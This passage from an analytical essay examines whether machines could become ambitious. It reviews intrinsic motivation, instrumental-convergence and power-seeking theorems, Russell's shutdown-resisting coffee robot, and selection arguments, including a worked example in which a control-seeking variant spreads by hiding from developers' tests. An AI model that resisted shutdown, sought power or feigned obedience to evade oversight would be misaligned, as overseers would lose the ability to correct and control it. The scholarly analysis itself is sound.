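The goals an autotelic agent selects follow from a formula written by a person, as the sales program's targets did, but they also depend on the agent's history. If an engineer put one copy of a curious robot among blocks and another among drums, the two would soon be practising different things. The engineer wouldn't need to know in advance what either robot would encounter. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* (2018) explains that intrinsic rewards like the robot's can be computed from an agent's experience without knowledge of particular tasks.

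This is quite close to Pettigrove's account of how Joan came to study Welsh literature. The robot among the drums has abilities and an opportunity. Learning progress plays part of the role that interest played for Joan, because it leads the robot to choose one activity from many and keep at it, although nobody told it to drum.

In many autotelic agents, learning progress decides only which goal to select. While the agent is working towards a stack of four blocks, it gets its reward for completing the stack. A lawyer may similarly have chosen her profession because it was challenging, and now want to win her case. This counts against the objection that the robot only wants learning progress and drums as a means to it. O'Reilly makes a related complaint about reinforcement learning in general, that its models typically have one overriding goal, to gather as much reward as possible.

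A second objection is that reward always comes from outside the learner. Diagrams of reinforcement learning suggest this because they usually put the source of reward in the "environment". Barto argues that this is a misunderstanding, because the "agent" in the diagram is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. The source of reward is in another part of the same animal or robot, like the reward system in a brain. He is right, but being inside a machine does not make a goal the machine's own, since a thermostat's set point is also inside the thermostat.

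The designer's formula therefore leaves the machine with a goal somewhere between the sales program's borrowed target and Joan's vocation. The goal is the machine's own, at least in the sense that nobody else chose it and the machine's history explains it, but the designer set the standard by which the machine chose. Some might call the goal borrowed for that reason, but the usual reply is that Joan did not choose what would interest her either.

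Most clearly, the robot lacks a reason to mind losing its drums. If somebody took them away, its learning progress would fall to zero and it would select another goal. O'Reilly thinks that models of human motivation need to experience something like frustration when they cannot make progress. Engineers can already build this if it only means that the model tries harder or changes its plan. But if failure must also feel bad, none of these formulas provides that, and nobody knows how to tell whether a machine has the feeling.

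Ma and Narayanan avoid the problem by treating the ability to create new goals, like feeling and consciousness, as a human property that intelligence does not require. They may be right about intelligence. But an agent that excelled at earning money, and did so only because a user had told it to, would have no more ambition of its own than a good accountant working for an ambitious client.

### Rank needs more than company

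A machine could have all three drives even if it were the only agent in the world. The homeostatic reward depends on the machine's own internal levels, learning progress on its own errors, and empowerment on its own options. A second agent may well get in the way. If the first agent is at the centre of the grid and the second stands in the next cell, the first has four options instead of five, and its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 2. This gives the first agent a reason to keep others at a distance, but it would react the same way to a pillar in that cell.

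Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, gave simulated agents motives that sound more social, namely power, affiliation and achievement. They modelled these motives by varying the size of payoff an agent likes most, and found that agents with different motives behaved differently when they played games in pairs. In one of these games, the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does. But an agent that likes a payoff of 3 better than a payoff of 4 will cooperate with a partner who cooperates, so for that agent the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

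But even the agents with a power motive respond to the size of their own payoff, not to whether it is larger than the other player's. If the payoff for joint cooperation were raised from 3 to 5, an agent that wants as much as possible for itself would cooperate with a cooperative partner, because defecting would earn it only 4. An agent that cares only about finishing ahead would still defect, giving up a point to win by 4 to 1.

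In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) found that an agent's own needs did little to make it respond to another's. They simulated two agents whose energy was either high or low. Only one, the possessor, had food, and at each step it could eat or pass the food to its partner. A possessor whose reward depended on its own energy hardly ever passed food, and letting it observe its partner's energy made no real difference. It shared only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own.

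The change follows from the arithmetic. In this experiment an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, passing food gives the possessor a one-in-ten chance of running low itself, an average loss of about 0.29 at the next step. It gains nothing in return unless the coupling is present, in which case it gains half of the partner's relief, about 1.47.

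If Yoshida and Man had subtracted half of the partner's drive instead of adding it, the possessor would have gained 1.47 whenever its partner ran low, giving it a crude interest in being better off than another agent. The same two agents, with the same bodies and food, could thus be generous, indifferent or spiteful, depending on one term that the programmer put into the reward.

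## Power as a means to almost any goal (2008–2026)

An agent with an empowerment drive seeks control because its designer rewards it for having control. A machine might also seek control without that reward, because control would help it achieve another goal. Suppose a system's only final goal is to catalogue every species of beetle. It will catalogue fewer species if someone switches it off or changes its goal, and more if it has better image recognition or money for expeditions. So it has reasons to stay on, keep its goal, improve itself and gather resources, even if it values none of these for its own sake.

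Omohundro (2008) gave an early general version of this argument in *The basic AI drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them, so a drive in this sense need not be an urge. One exception, mentioned in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

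In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form, known as instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is convergent if reaching it would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. He also held that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, however trivial, and imagined a superintelligent machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that many, if not all, of the proposed convergent goals are forms of power, since survival, information and money all let an agent do more.

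The argument does not require machines to have the human instincts that researchers such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador say they would lack. Boden nevertheless thought that Omohundro had begged the question by assuming that AI systems can be highly motivated and can care about their own preservation, when the dispute is over whether they can care about anything.

Boden is right that Omohundro's argument does not explain how a machine could come to care, but Omohundro can predict its behaviour without assuming that it cares. A chess program that learns only from winning and losing still comes to guard its queen, because losing the queen makes defeat more likely. It would do so whether or not it minded being beaten. The beetle cataloguer might likewise protect its power supply and resist being switched off, though Boden's objection is a good reason not to call this a desire to live.

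### Four end states

Suppose a household robot can switch itself off for good in its cupboard, or stay on and settle permanently in the library, the garden or the workshop. Nobody knows what it values, so let chance give each of the four end states a value, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have no chance of occurring, and each state is as likely as any other to have the highest value:

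chance that switching off is best = 1/4

chance that staying on is best = 3/4

Although the robot in this example has no wish to survive, staying on is usually better because it leads to three end states, while switching off leads to one. If there were 99 rooms to settle in, staying on would be better 99 times in 100.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They defined an agent's power in a state as roughly the value of the best future it can reach from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the value the robot places on each outcome is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, its power is 1/2 once it is off, because only one outcome is left. If it stays on, it can choose the best of three outcomes, which has an average value of 3/4.

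They also wanted a result that did not depend on how likely each goal was, so they took any set of rewards and considered every way of rearranging them among the states. If the robot's end states have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements. The highest value, 4, goes to switching off in 6 arrangements and to one of the rooms in the other 18.

The proof shows that whenever switching off is best, exchanging its value with the library's makes the library best, so the arrangements that favour switching off cannot outnumber those that favour staying on. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in a small environment much like the robot's, with one shutdown state and three others in which the agent can remain, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least three-quarters of the arrangements.

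The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single state, but a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other states. An optimal player will therefore avoid immediate death under most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unrelated to the game's real scoring. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one assignment in a million would favour dying at once.

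### What the theorem requires

The theorem is about optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It assumes a finite world in which the agent always knows what state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks such systems cannot observe all the relevant facts.

Their result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over the long run. Suppose that staying on leads first to a corridor and then to the three rooms. A robot that values only the next moment will compare only the cupboard and the corridor, and if its values are random, it is equally likely to prefer either.

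Even for a far-sighted agent, the action that gives more power is not always the better one. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route can reach three end states and another can reach only two of them. With random rewards, the first route is best only a third of the time. In the other cases, both routes reach the agent's favourite end state, and the first route is a detour. Similarly, a school-leaver who already knows she wants to be a nurse may have no use for an extra year of general science, even if it would also qualify her to study engineering.

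Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but add that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from anyone else.

### Goals that are not random

The figure of three-quarters depends partly on how one counts end states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where only some harmless internal process happens, such as counting sheep. If the household robot's cupboard led to six dream states, six of its nine end states would be in Dreamland, and a robot with random values would prefer to go there two times in three.

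If this is right, engineers can easily make machines retire. If that seems absurd, it is because any sensible robot would see that the six dream states are practically the same and value them alike. In that case, the number of states is not a good way to predict what the robot would do, either in Dreamland or in the original example.

Engineers also don't choose a robot's values at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doubts that a different upbringing could easily have swapped them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime.

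Suppose engineers train the household robot to value switching off above everything else when its owner asks, and the training works 98 times in 100. The chance that the robot prefers to stay on is then about 2%, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements of its values (75%) favour staying on. If engineers instead reward the robot only for finished housework, the chance could be well above 75%, because the robot can't do housework while switched off, so almost any goal it learns will favour staying on.

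Three-quarters is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows nothing about the robot's goals, but people who train a system know something about its goals. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

### When more power helps whatever the goal

Tarsney asked how much one can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. His agents maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He assumes their goals are set at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goal. On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

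Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With little money, an agent can give any one of them a probability of 50% and each of the others 25%. With more money, it can give its chosen outcome 80% and the others 10% each. If the agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the money improves its prospects:

with little money = (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0) = 0.625

with more money = (0.8 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.85

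The money would help the agent reach whichever outcome it preferred. Tarsney proved that when power widens the range of outcomes an agent can reach in every direction like this, the agent will choose power with probability 1.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warned in 2024 that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his result also implies that agents will take risks for power. Suppose that trying to get the money has a chance *p* of ending in the outcome the agent values at 0. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × 0.85 is more than 0.625, so this agent would accept a risk of up to about 26%.

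Survival and information fit Tarsney's account fairly well. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, but it also has other options. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it. Resources fit less well, because few of them help with every possible goal.

Other kinds of power have less influence on which action an agent chooses. Suppose one action gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while a second lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent that prefers A to B will take the first action, and one that prefers B to A will take the second. With random goals, either preference is equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to take the second action.

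Most real choices involve this kind of trade-off. Money might help an agent bring about A or B, while allies would help it bring about C, and nobody can say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney proved that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. He thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an agent with that much power could bring about almost any outcome, so it would give up very little by choosing power over the alternatives.

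Tarsney supports the claim that power is useful for most goals, but leaves doubts about how often this will predict behaviour. He also calls the assumption that agents maximize expected utility substantive, and says he is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophic risk deserves.

### From useful to worth any price

Thorstad argues that people who rely on instrumental convergence often conflate claims that need separate support. Power may increase an agent's chance of reaching its goals, but the agent may not seek it, or may not seek enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

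According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that machines would seek power in a troubling way without assuming more about what the machines want.

The bank example works because Thorstad has several values that compete with his wish for money. An agent whose only goal is to catalogue beetles has no competing values, so the argument depends largely on whether real systems will have them. To support the view that they will, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that the model can recognise an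 outrageous plan when a user describes it, but weak evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task, when the harmful step may be less obvious and nobody has asked about it.

### Whether anyone could calculate the best plan

Heylighen objects that no machine could work out which actions would best serve a realistic goal. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10^88 sequences to compare. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible sequences. He also argues that a paperclip machine could never remove every obstacle to its plans, because the obstacles would include hurricanes, termites, rust and software bugs, and replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would create more rust.

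This is a serious problem for anyone who applies a theorem about optimal policies directly to real machines. But an agent can seek power without calculating the best plan. Chess programs beat the strongest human players without examining every sequence, and like Simon's satisficing player they can settle for a move that seems good enough. An agent also doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to see that money would help. People keep savings because money is especially useful when they can't predict what will go wrong.

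Heylighen has a better argument, which is that a language model chooses steps that seem plausible in context rather than testing each one only against a single final goal. He says many values learned from human text affect what seems plausible, so a model asked to increase paperclip production would not suggest using human flesh, even if that were technically possible. He thinks a flexible intelligence needs many values that restrain one another, as people have.

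If he is right, a language model is closer to Thorstad outside the bank than to a machine with one goal. But human plans often include raising money and gaining allies and influence, so a model that follows plausible human plans would have learned those steps too. Heylighen's argument makes unlimited power-seeking less likely, but it doesn't rule out the ordinary kind. Experiments are needed to find out how far models go.

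### Whether this would be ambition

Suppose a woman runs for parliament solely to get a law passed against lead paint. For five years she raises money, makes allies and defeats rivals, and the newspapers call her ambitious. When the law passes, she resigns. If the government had promised in her first week of campaigning to pass the law, she would have stopped then. She behaves much like an ambitious politician, but she wants office only while it can help get the law passed.

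A machine that seeks power as a means could be persistent in the same way. It could also be fairly general, since money, skill and influence help in many fields, and it would compete with anyone who wanted the same resources. But it would seek a literary prize only if the prize brought in money or influence, and it would accept second place if that were enough for its purpose.

In principle its striving should end when more power stops helping, but that may take a very long time. A goal such as making as many paperclips as possible has no natural end. Even a limited goal can give lasting reasons to keep power. The woman might stay in parliament for life to prevent anyone from repealing her law, and the beetle cataloguer can always search again for a species it missed. Simon's rules for stopping at "good enough" would help if the designers included them.

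The exact final goal also matters. Heylighen's conference-planning agent drops its subgoals when the user cancels, as it should if its final goal is to do what the user wants. An agent whose final goal is that the conference takes place might behave identically until the user decides to cancel. By Omohundro's argument, it would then have a reason to prevent the cancellation, because cancelling is an obstacle to its goal.

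Seeking power does not by itself make either agent ambitious. Unlike the woman who wants one law, a politician who simply wants to rise would still want office after the law had passed. Human ambition often serves other ends, such as security for a family, but tends to continue after people have achieved them.

However, a system can come to value a means as an end. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also developed a goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He points out that this was a very simple system, and thinks a language model would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Still, keys are useful only for opening things, whereas money and influence help with many tasks. If a system learned over its training to value those for their own sake, it would keep seeking them after they stopped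 helping with anything else. That would be much closer to ambition than anything the beetle cataloguer does.

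## Ambition as a product of natural selection (2015–2026)

People may want high rank even when it brings them nothing, much as the agent went on collecting keys it no longer needed. High rank often brings animals food and mates, so natural selection can favour individuals that want rank for its own sake. Several well-known scientists think human ambition began this way, and conclude that machines will not share it unless somebody builds it in.

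In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributed history's despots to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in the human brain. He found it telling that people who predict disaster from artificial intelligence seldom imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

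Pinker allows that machines can have purposes. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains purpose by feedback, as Wiener did. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. He thinks people who fear power-hungry machines have mistaken this combination for intelligence itself.

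### Elephants and orangutans

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*. They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Among our ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain dominance and reproduce, so we tend to assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate go together.

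Zador and LeCun suggested that we might think differently about dominance if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun concluded that seeking dominance is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

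Three kinds of animal are too few to establish a correlation, but comparing the sexes is useful. Male elephants are presumably not much cleverer than females, and both sexes evolved, so neither intelligence nor having evolved can explain why the males fight more. According to Zador and LeCun themselves, the males fight because winning gives them something scarce. To predict whether machines will seek dominance, we would therefore need to know what they could gain by it, as well as whether they evolved.

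Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. This would be true even if intelligence made people much more likely to seek power. If the smartest 1% were five times as likely as everyone else to seek it, they would make up only about 5% of those who did. In the Terman study, more able people did tend to be more ambitious.

### What people inherit and what they learn

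Ambitious people usually want respect, which is different from dominance. In their review *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems useful to them. They distinguished it from power, which makes people defer whether or not they want to. They excluded studies of dominance through fear, and noted that few scholars, if any, believe people have a fundamental need for dominance.

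Anderson and colleagues set four tests for a fundamental motive. Satisfying it must affect long-term well-being, it must drive many kinds of behaviour, it must not be merely a means of satisfying another motive, and it must appear across cultures and personalities. They concluded that the desire for status passes all four.

Across one set of studies in the review, covering friends, colleagues and neighbours, people one standard deviation higher in status were, on average, 0.45 of a standard deviation higher in well-being. The link remained after researchers controlled for how far people felt liked and accepted. Another study followed business students into their first jobs and found that their well-being rose or fell with their status. In data from more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected reported greater well-being in every region examined.

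People also seem to care about having more status than others. *Striving for superiority* reports an experiment in which 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everybody had it. This is some evidence for Burton's view that ambitious people want to stand out, although it does not show that all of them do.

This is good evidence that people want status, but they might have learned to want it. Anderson and colleagues point out that high status brings attention, influence and scarce resources in every human society, which would give people a reason to pursue it even without an evolved desire for it. The evidence that the desire evolved comes partly from reproduction. According to *Tandem Androgenic and Psychological Shifts in Male Reproductive Effort*, higher status goes with greater reproductive success in many animal populations. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari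 and the Aché of Paraguay, higher-status men have more surviving children.

According to the same paper, testosterone levels closely follow the results of dominance contests in many mammals, and higher levels may encourage further attempts to gain or keep status. If so, winning raises testosterone, which makes the winner readier to compete again, much as the thermostat with positive feedback raised its set point after each success.

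But testosterone does more than make people domineering. In *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases*, Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023) describe it as encouraging whatever behaviour helps a person gain or keep status in a particular situation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The study linked testosterone to dominant play after a player's status had risen, so the hormone's effect seems to depend on the person's rank. Zador and LeCun are right that machines have no testosterone, but an engineer could give a machine some other mechanism that responded to its rank.

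Studies of twins can help separate inheritance from upbringing. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are much more alike in some trait, genes probably account for part of the variation. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* measured persistence, which is one component of ambition, in 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs:

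| | Persistence |
|---|---|
| Correlation between identical twins | 0.56 |
| Correlation between fraternal twins | 0.11 |
| Share of variation attributed to genes | 52% |
| Share attributed to the environment twins have in common | 0% |
| Share attributed to experiences particular to each twin | 48% |

The last share also includes measurement error. The 52% is less certain than it looks, because the model behind it assumes that the effects of genes add up. Under that assumption, the fraternal twins should have correlated at about half of 0.56, or 0.28, but they correlated at only 0.11.

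Heritability is also weak evidence of whether natural selection produced a trait. It measures how far genes account for differences between people, and a trait that everyone evolved to have may hardly vary. Humans evolved to have two eyes, but genes may explain little of the variation in how many eyes people have, since most people with fewer than two lost one through injury or disease.

Persistence is also different from concern with rank, on which there has been less genetic research. In *Basic or Adaptation*, Junkins, Briley and Derringer (2024) noted that no earlier work had measured genetic and environmental influences on agency, their term for self-focused dominance and assertiveness.

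People learn what counts as success. Anderson and colleagues observe that hunting skill brings status in many small traditional societies, while skill at brainstorming brings it in a design firm. People probably inherit some readiness to care about their standing and learn from others what will improve it. A machine trained on human writing might learn what wins admiration without having any wish to be admired.

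### The robot that fetches coffee

Zador and LeCun argued that machines need not have a survival instinct, since they did not evolve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed in a Facebook discussion, which The Next Web reported in October 2019. The full exchange appears in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the chance is 1% and the coffee is worth 1:

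leave the person alone = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

press the button = 1

The robot presses the button, although nobody gave it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. If harming a person reduced the robot's reward by 10, pressing the button would earn it 1 − 10 = −9, and it would leave the person alone. He added that designers could correct an objective that turned out badly, as societies do with laws. Zador thought attacking people would rarely be the best plan in practice, because they would retaliate.

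Russell answered that people already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook no longer chose content to maximize clicks, and Russell took this as an admission that the company had given the wrong objective to a system used by billions of people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, thought the main disagreement was over whether people could make machines' objectives match human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

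Russell's hypothetical coffee-fetching robot did not evolve, but it resists being switched off because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. It is no more ambitious than the politician who wanted only a law against lead paint. As LeCun pointed out, the robot's self-preservation instinct would disappear once it had brought the coffee.

LeCun also argued that goals adopted as means to other goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans, which are not social, would try to dominate one another. But he and Zador wrote in their article that male orangutans do sometimes fight over females. An animal that lives alone also has little use for subordinates, while a machine that works with people and other machines would often have more to gain by controlling them.

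In a later post on social media, LeCun again denied that intelligence leads to dominance. He compared future AI systems to people who work for politicians and business leaders, saying that these staff are often smarter than their bosses but most do not want to replace them. One critic replied that LeCun was assuming engineers would know how to build such a system, and that dictators often start as loyal subordinates.

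The comparison supports LeCun's claim, which Russell had not denied, that great intelligence need not bring ambition. But it leaves out that leaders get loyal staff by choosing among applicants and dismissing people they do not trust. AI developers also keep some systems and discard others, so it may no longer be true that machines have undergone no selection.

### Whether machines now undergo selection

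Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that machines will develop ambition. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes or life: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

AI systems could easily meet the conditions for natural selection, because companies adapt systems to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and imitate successful rivals. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Google's Chrome spread because it had features that users wanted, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

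Hendrycks expects competition to favour less scrupulous agents. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, but can also break the law when that would be profitable and safe. It may rarely do so, but over time it will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy it. Hendrycks thinks the same pressure would favour agents that deceive people, gain influence and avoid being switched off. These traits could also spread quickly, since new generations of software need not be decades apart.

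He calls such agents selfish, meaning only that they behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, whatever he intends, because their mother will then mate with him sooner. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

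Selfishness in this sense is very different from ambition. Butler's machines spread because people found them useful, and a browser spreads without striving for anything. To reach a conclusion about motives, Hendrycks has to show that agents that strive will spread faster than merely useful ones. His example of the two companies gives some reason to think so, at least for agents that pursue profit by any means they can get away with, but no reason to expect agents that care about their rank.

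### A variant at 1%

The outcome also depends on who does the selecting. Suppose that 1% of the copies of an agent belong to a variant that seeks more control than its task requires. In each round, every copy of this variant leaves 1.1 copies on average, and every other copy leaves 1.0. After one round:

variant's share = (0.01 × 1.1) ÷ (0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1.0) ≈ 1.1%

The variant starts with one copy for every 99 others, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. It first makes up more than half of all copies after 49 rounds, when 1.1^49 exceeds 99. After 97 rounds it makes up more than 99%.

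If developers instead dislike the variant and reduce its copying rate to 0.9, it makes up about 0.006% of the copies after 49 rounds. Lewontin's three conditions hold in both cases, so we cannot use them to predict whether control-seeking will spread.

In their reply to Hendrycks, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but say that Hendrycks moves from this minimal definition to a narrower one. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which of them will reproduce. When people choose, it produces whatever they want. Dog breeders, for example, have mostly wanted gentle, obedient dogs, and they usually stop breeding a dog that attacks people.

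Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated by this standard too, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They do not think this makes the systems safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might want AI systems that are good at killing.

### Whether developers can select what they want

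Hendrycks could answer that companies under pressure will not choose as carefully as dog breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid airlines they do not trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and legal settlements later contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

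Air safety improved partly because crashes are hard to hide, but a harmful tendency in an AI system may be much harder to see, particularly if users like its effects. Hendrycks notes that a product can spread merely by appearing useful. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. Developers who choose among systems by their behaviour are similarly limited, and may be selecting for the appearance of obedience.

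Suppose the variant in the example would leave 1.1 copies per round if nobody interfered, and developers test every copy and delete those they catch seeking control. The variant declines if they catch more than one in eleven, because catching exactly one in eleven would leave 1.1 × 10/11 = 1 copy per round. If the variant becomes better at hiding and they catch only one in twenty, it leaves 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 copies per round and makes up more than half the population after 105 rounds. Fairly poor tests would stop it, but only if they did not become worse as the variant changed.

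Boudry and Friederich consider whether a selfish system might work out which traits its developers want and pretend to have them. They object that this explanation is close to circular, because the system must already be selfish to have a reason to pretend. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

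The charge of circularity seems mistaken. Anyone who appeals to selection has to explain only why a variant spreads, not where it first came from, and a slight tendency to seek control could arise by accident in training. Boudry and Friederich are more convincing when they say that developers would respond. A bird that finds a cuckoo's egg cannot warn the rest of its species, but a developer who finds one deceptive system can look for the same fault in all the others.

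In *The Selfish Machine*, a blog post about the paper, Boudry (2025) says that current selection works against selfishness. Companies have hurried to change chatbots that encouraged suicide or urged a journalist to leave his spouse. But he and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems have shown signs of deception and manipulation that their developers did not intend. Such examples cannot show whether these tendencies are becoming more or less common overall. That would require measuring a tendency in successive versions of AI systems and comparing the results with which versions users chose and developers kept. Neither Hendrycks nor Boudry and Friederich provide such measurements.

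Boudry also observes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from farm animals, which still kick and struggle when distressed. He thinks AI developers should aim for systems with none of it. This may be easier for them than it was for breeders, since AI systems do not descend from wild animals. But language models learn from the writing of people, who have this instinct, so developers may still need to remove it.

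### What selection would have to reward

Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that AI systems might come to strive for dominance and resist being switched off if they escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computing power over many generations. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. Even then, they think, highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

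Such competition would not be enough to produce ambition. Bacteria and maple trees have competed under blind selection for a very long time, and neither cares about rank. Even selection for winning need not produce a wish to win. People have bred greyhounds to beat other greyhounds, but a racing greyhound may care only about catching the lure. Developers likewise publish comparisons of their models and keep those that do best, which could produce models that are good at the tests but indifferent to their rank.

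Concern with rank probably evolves only if individuals do better by keeping track of it. In many social animals, rank determines who gets contested food or mates, and an animal that knows its rank can avoid fights it would lose. Something similar could happen among trading agents that met the same rivals every day. An agent that recognised stronger rivals and avoided bidding against them would waste less money, and others might stop bidding against an agent with a reputation for never giving way.

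If the owners copied whichever agents earned most, concern with standing could spread among the agents without anyone intending it. The agents would still lack ambition if they cared only about trading. But if success in many kinds of work depended on standing, selection could favour a more general striving for it. Agents that had never been alive would then have ambition with the same kind of origin that Pinker proposes for ours.

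## Whether language models have goals of their own (2022–2026)

Machines might also get ambition from people's writing, without competing with one another. To predict the next words of a story or a speech, a language model often has to infer what somebody wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model, trained only to predict text, that completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a vice-president's job. David has been seeking the job himself, so he protects "his own ambitions" by giving her a lukewarm reference.

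A model that can write David's part doesn't necessarily want a promotion, just as a novelist who wrote it wouldn't necessarily want one. But developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards results, to make models better at long tasks such as repairing software. A language model therefore learns how ambitious people behave and also gets practice in persisting. The programs Dreyfus and McCarthy argued about in the 1970s had nothing like this combination.

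### Three theories of desire

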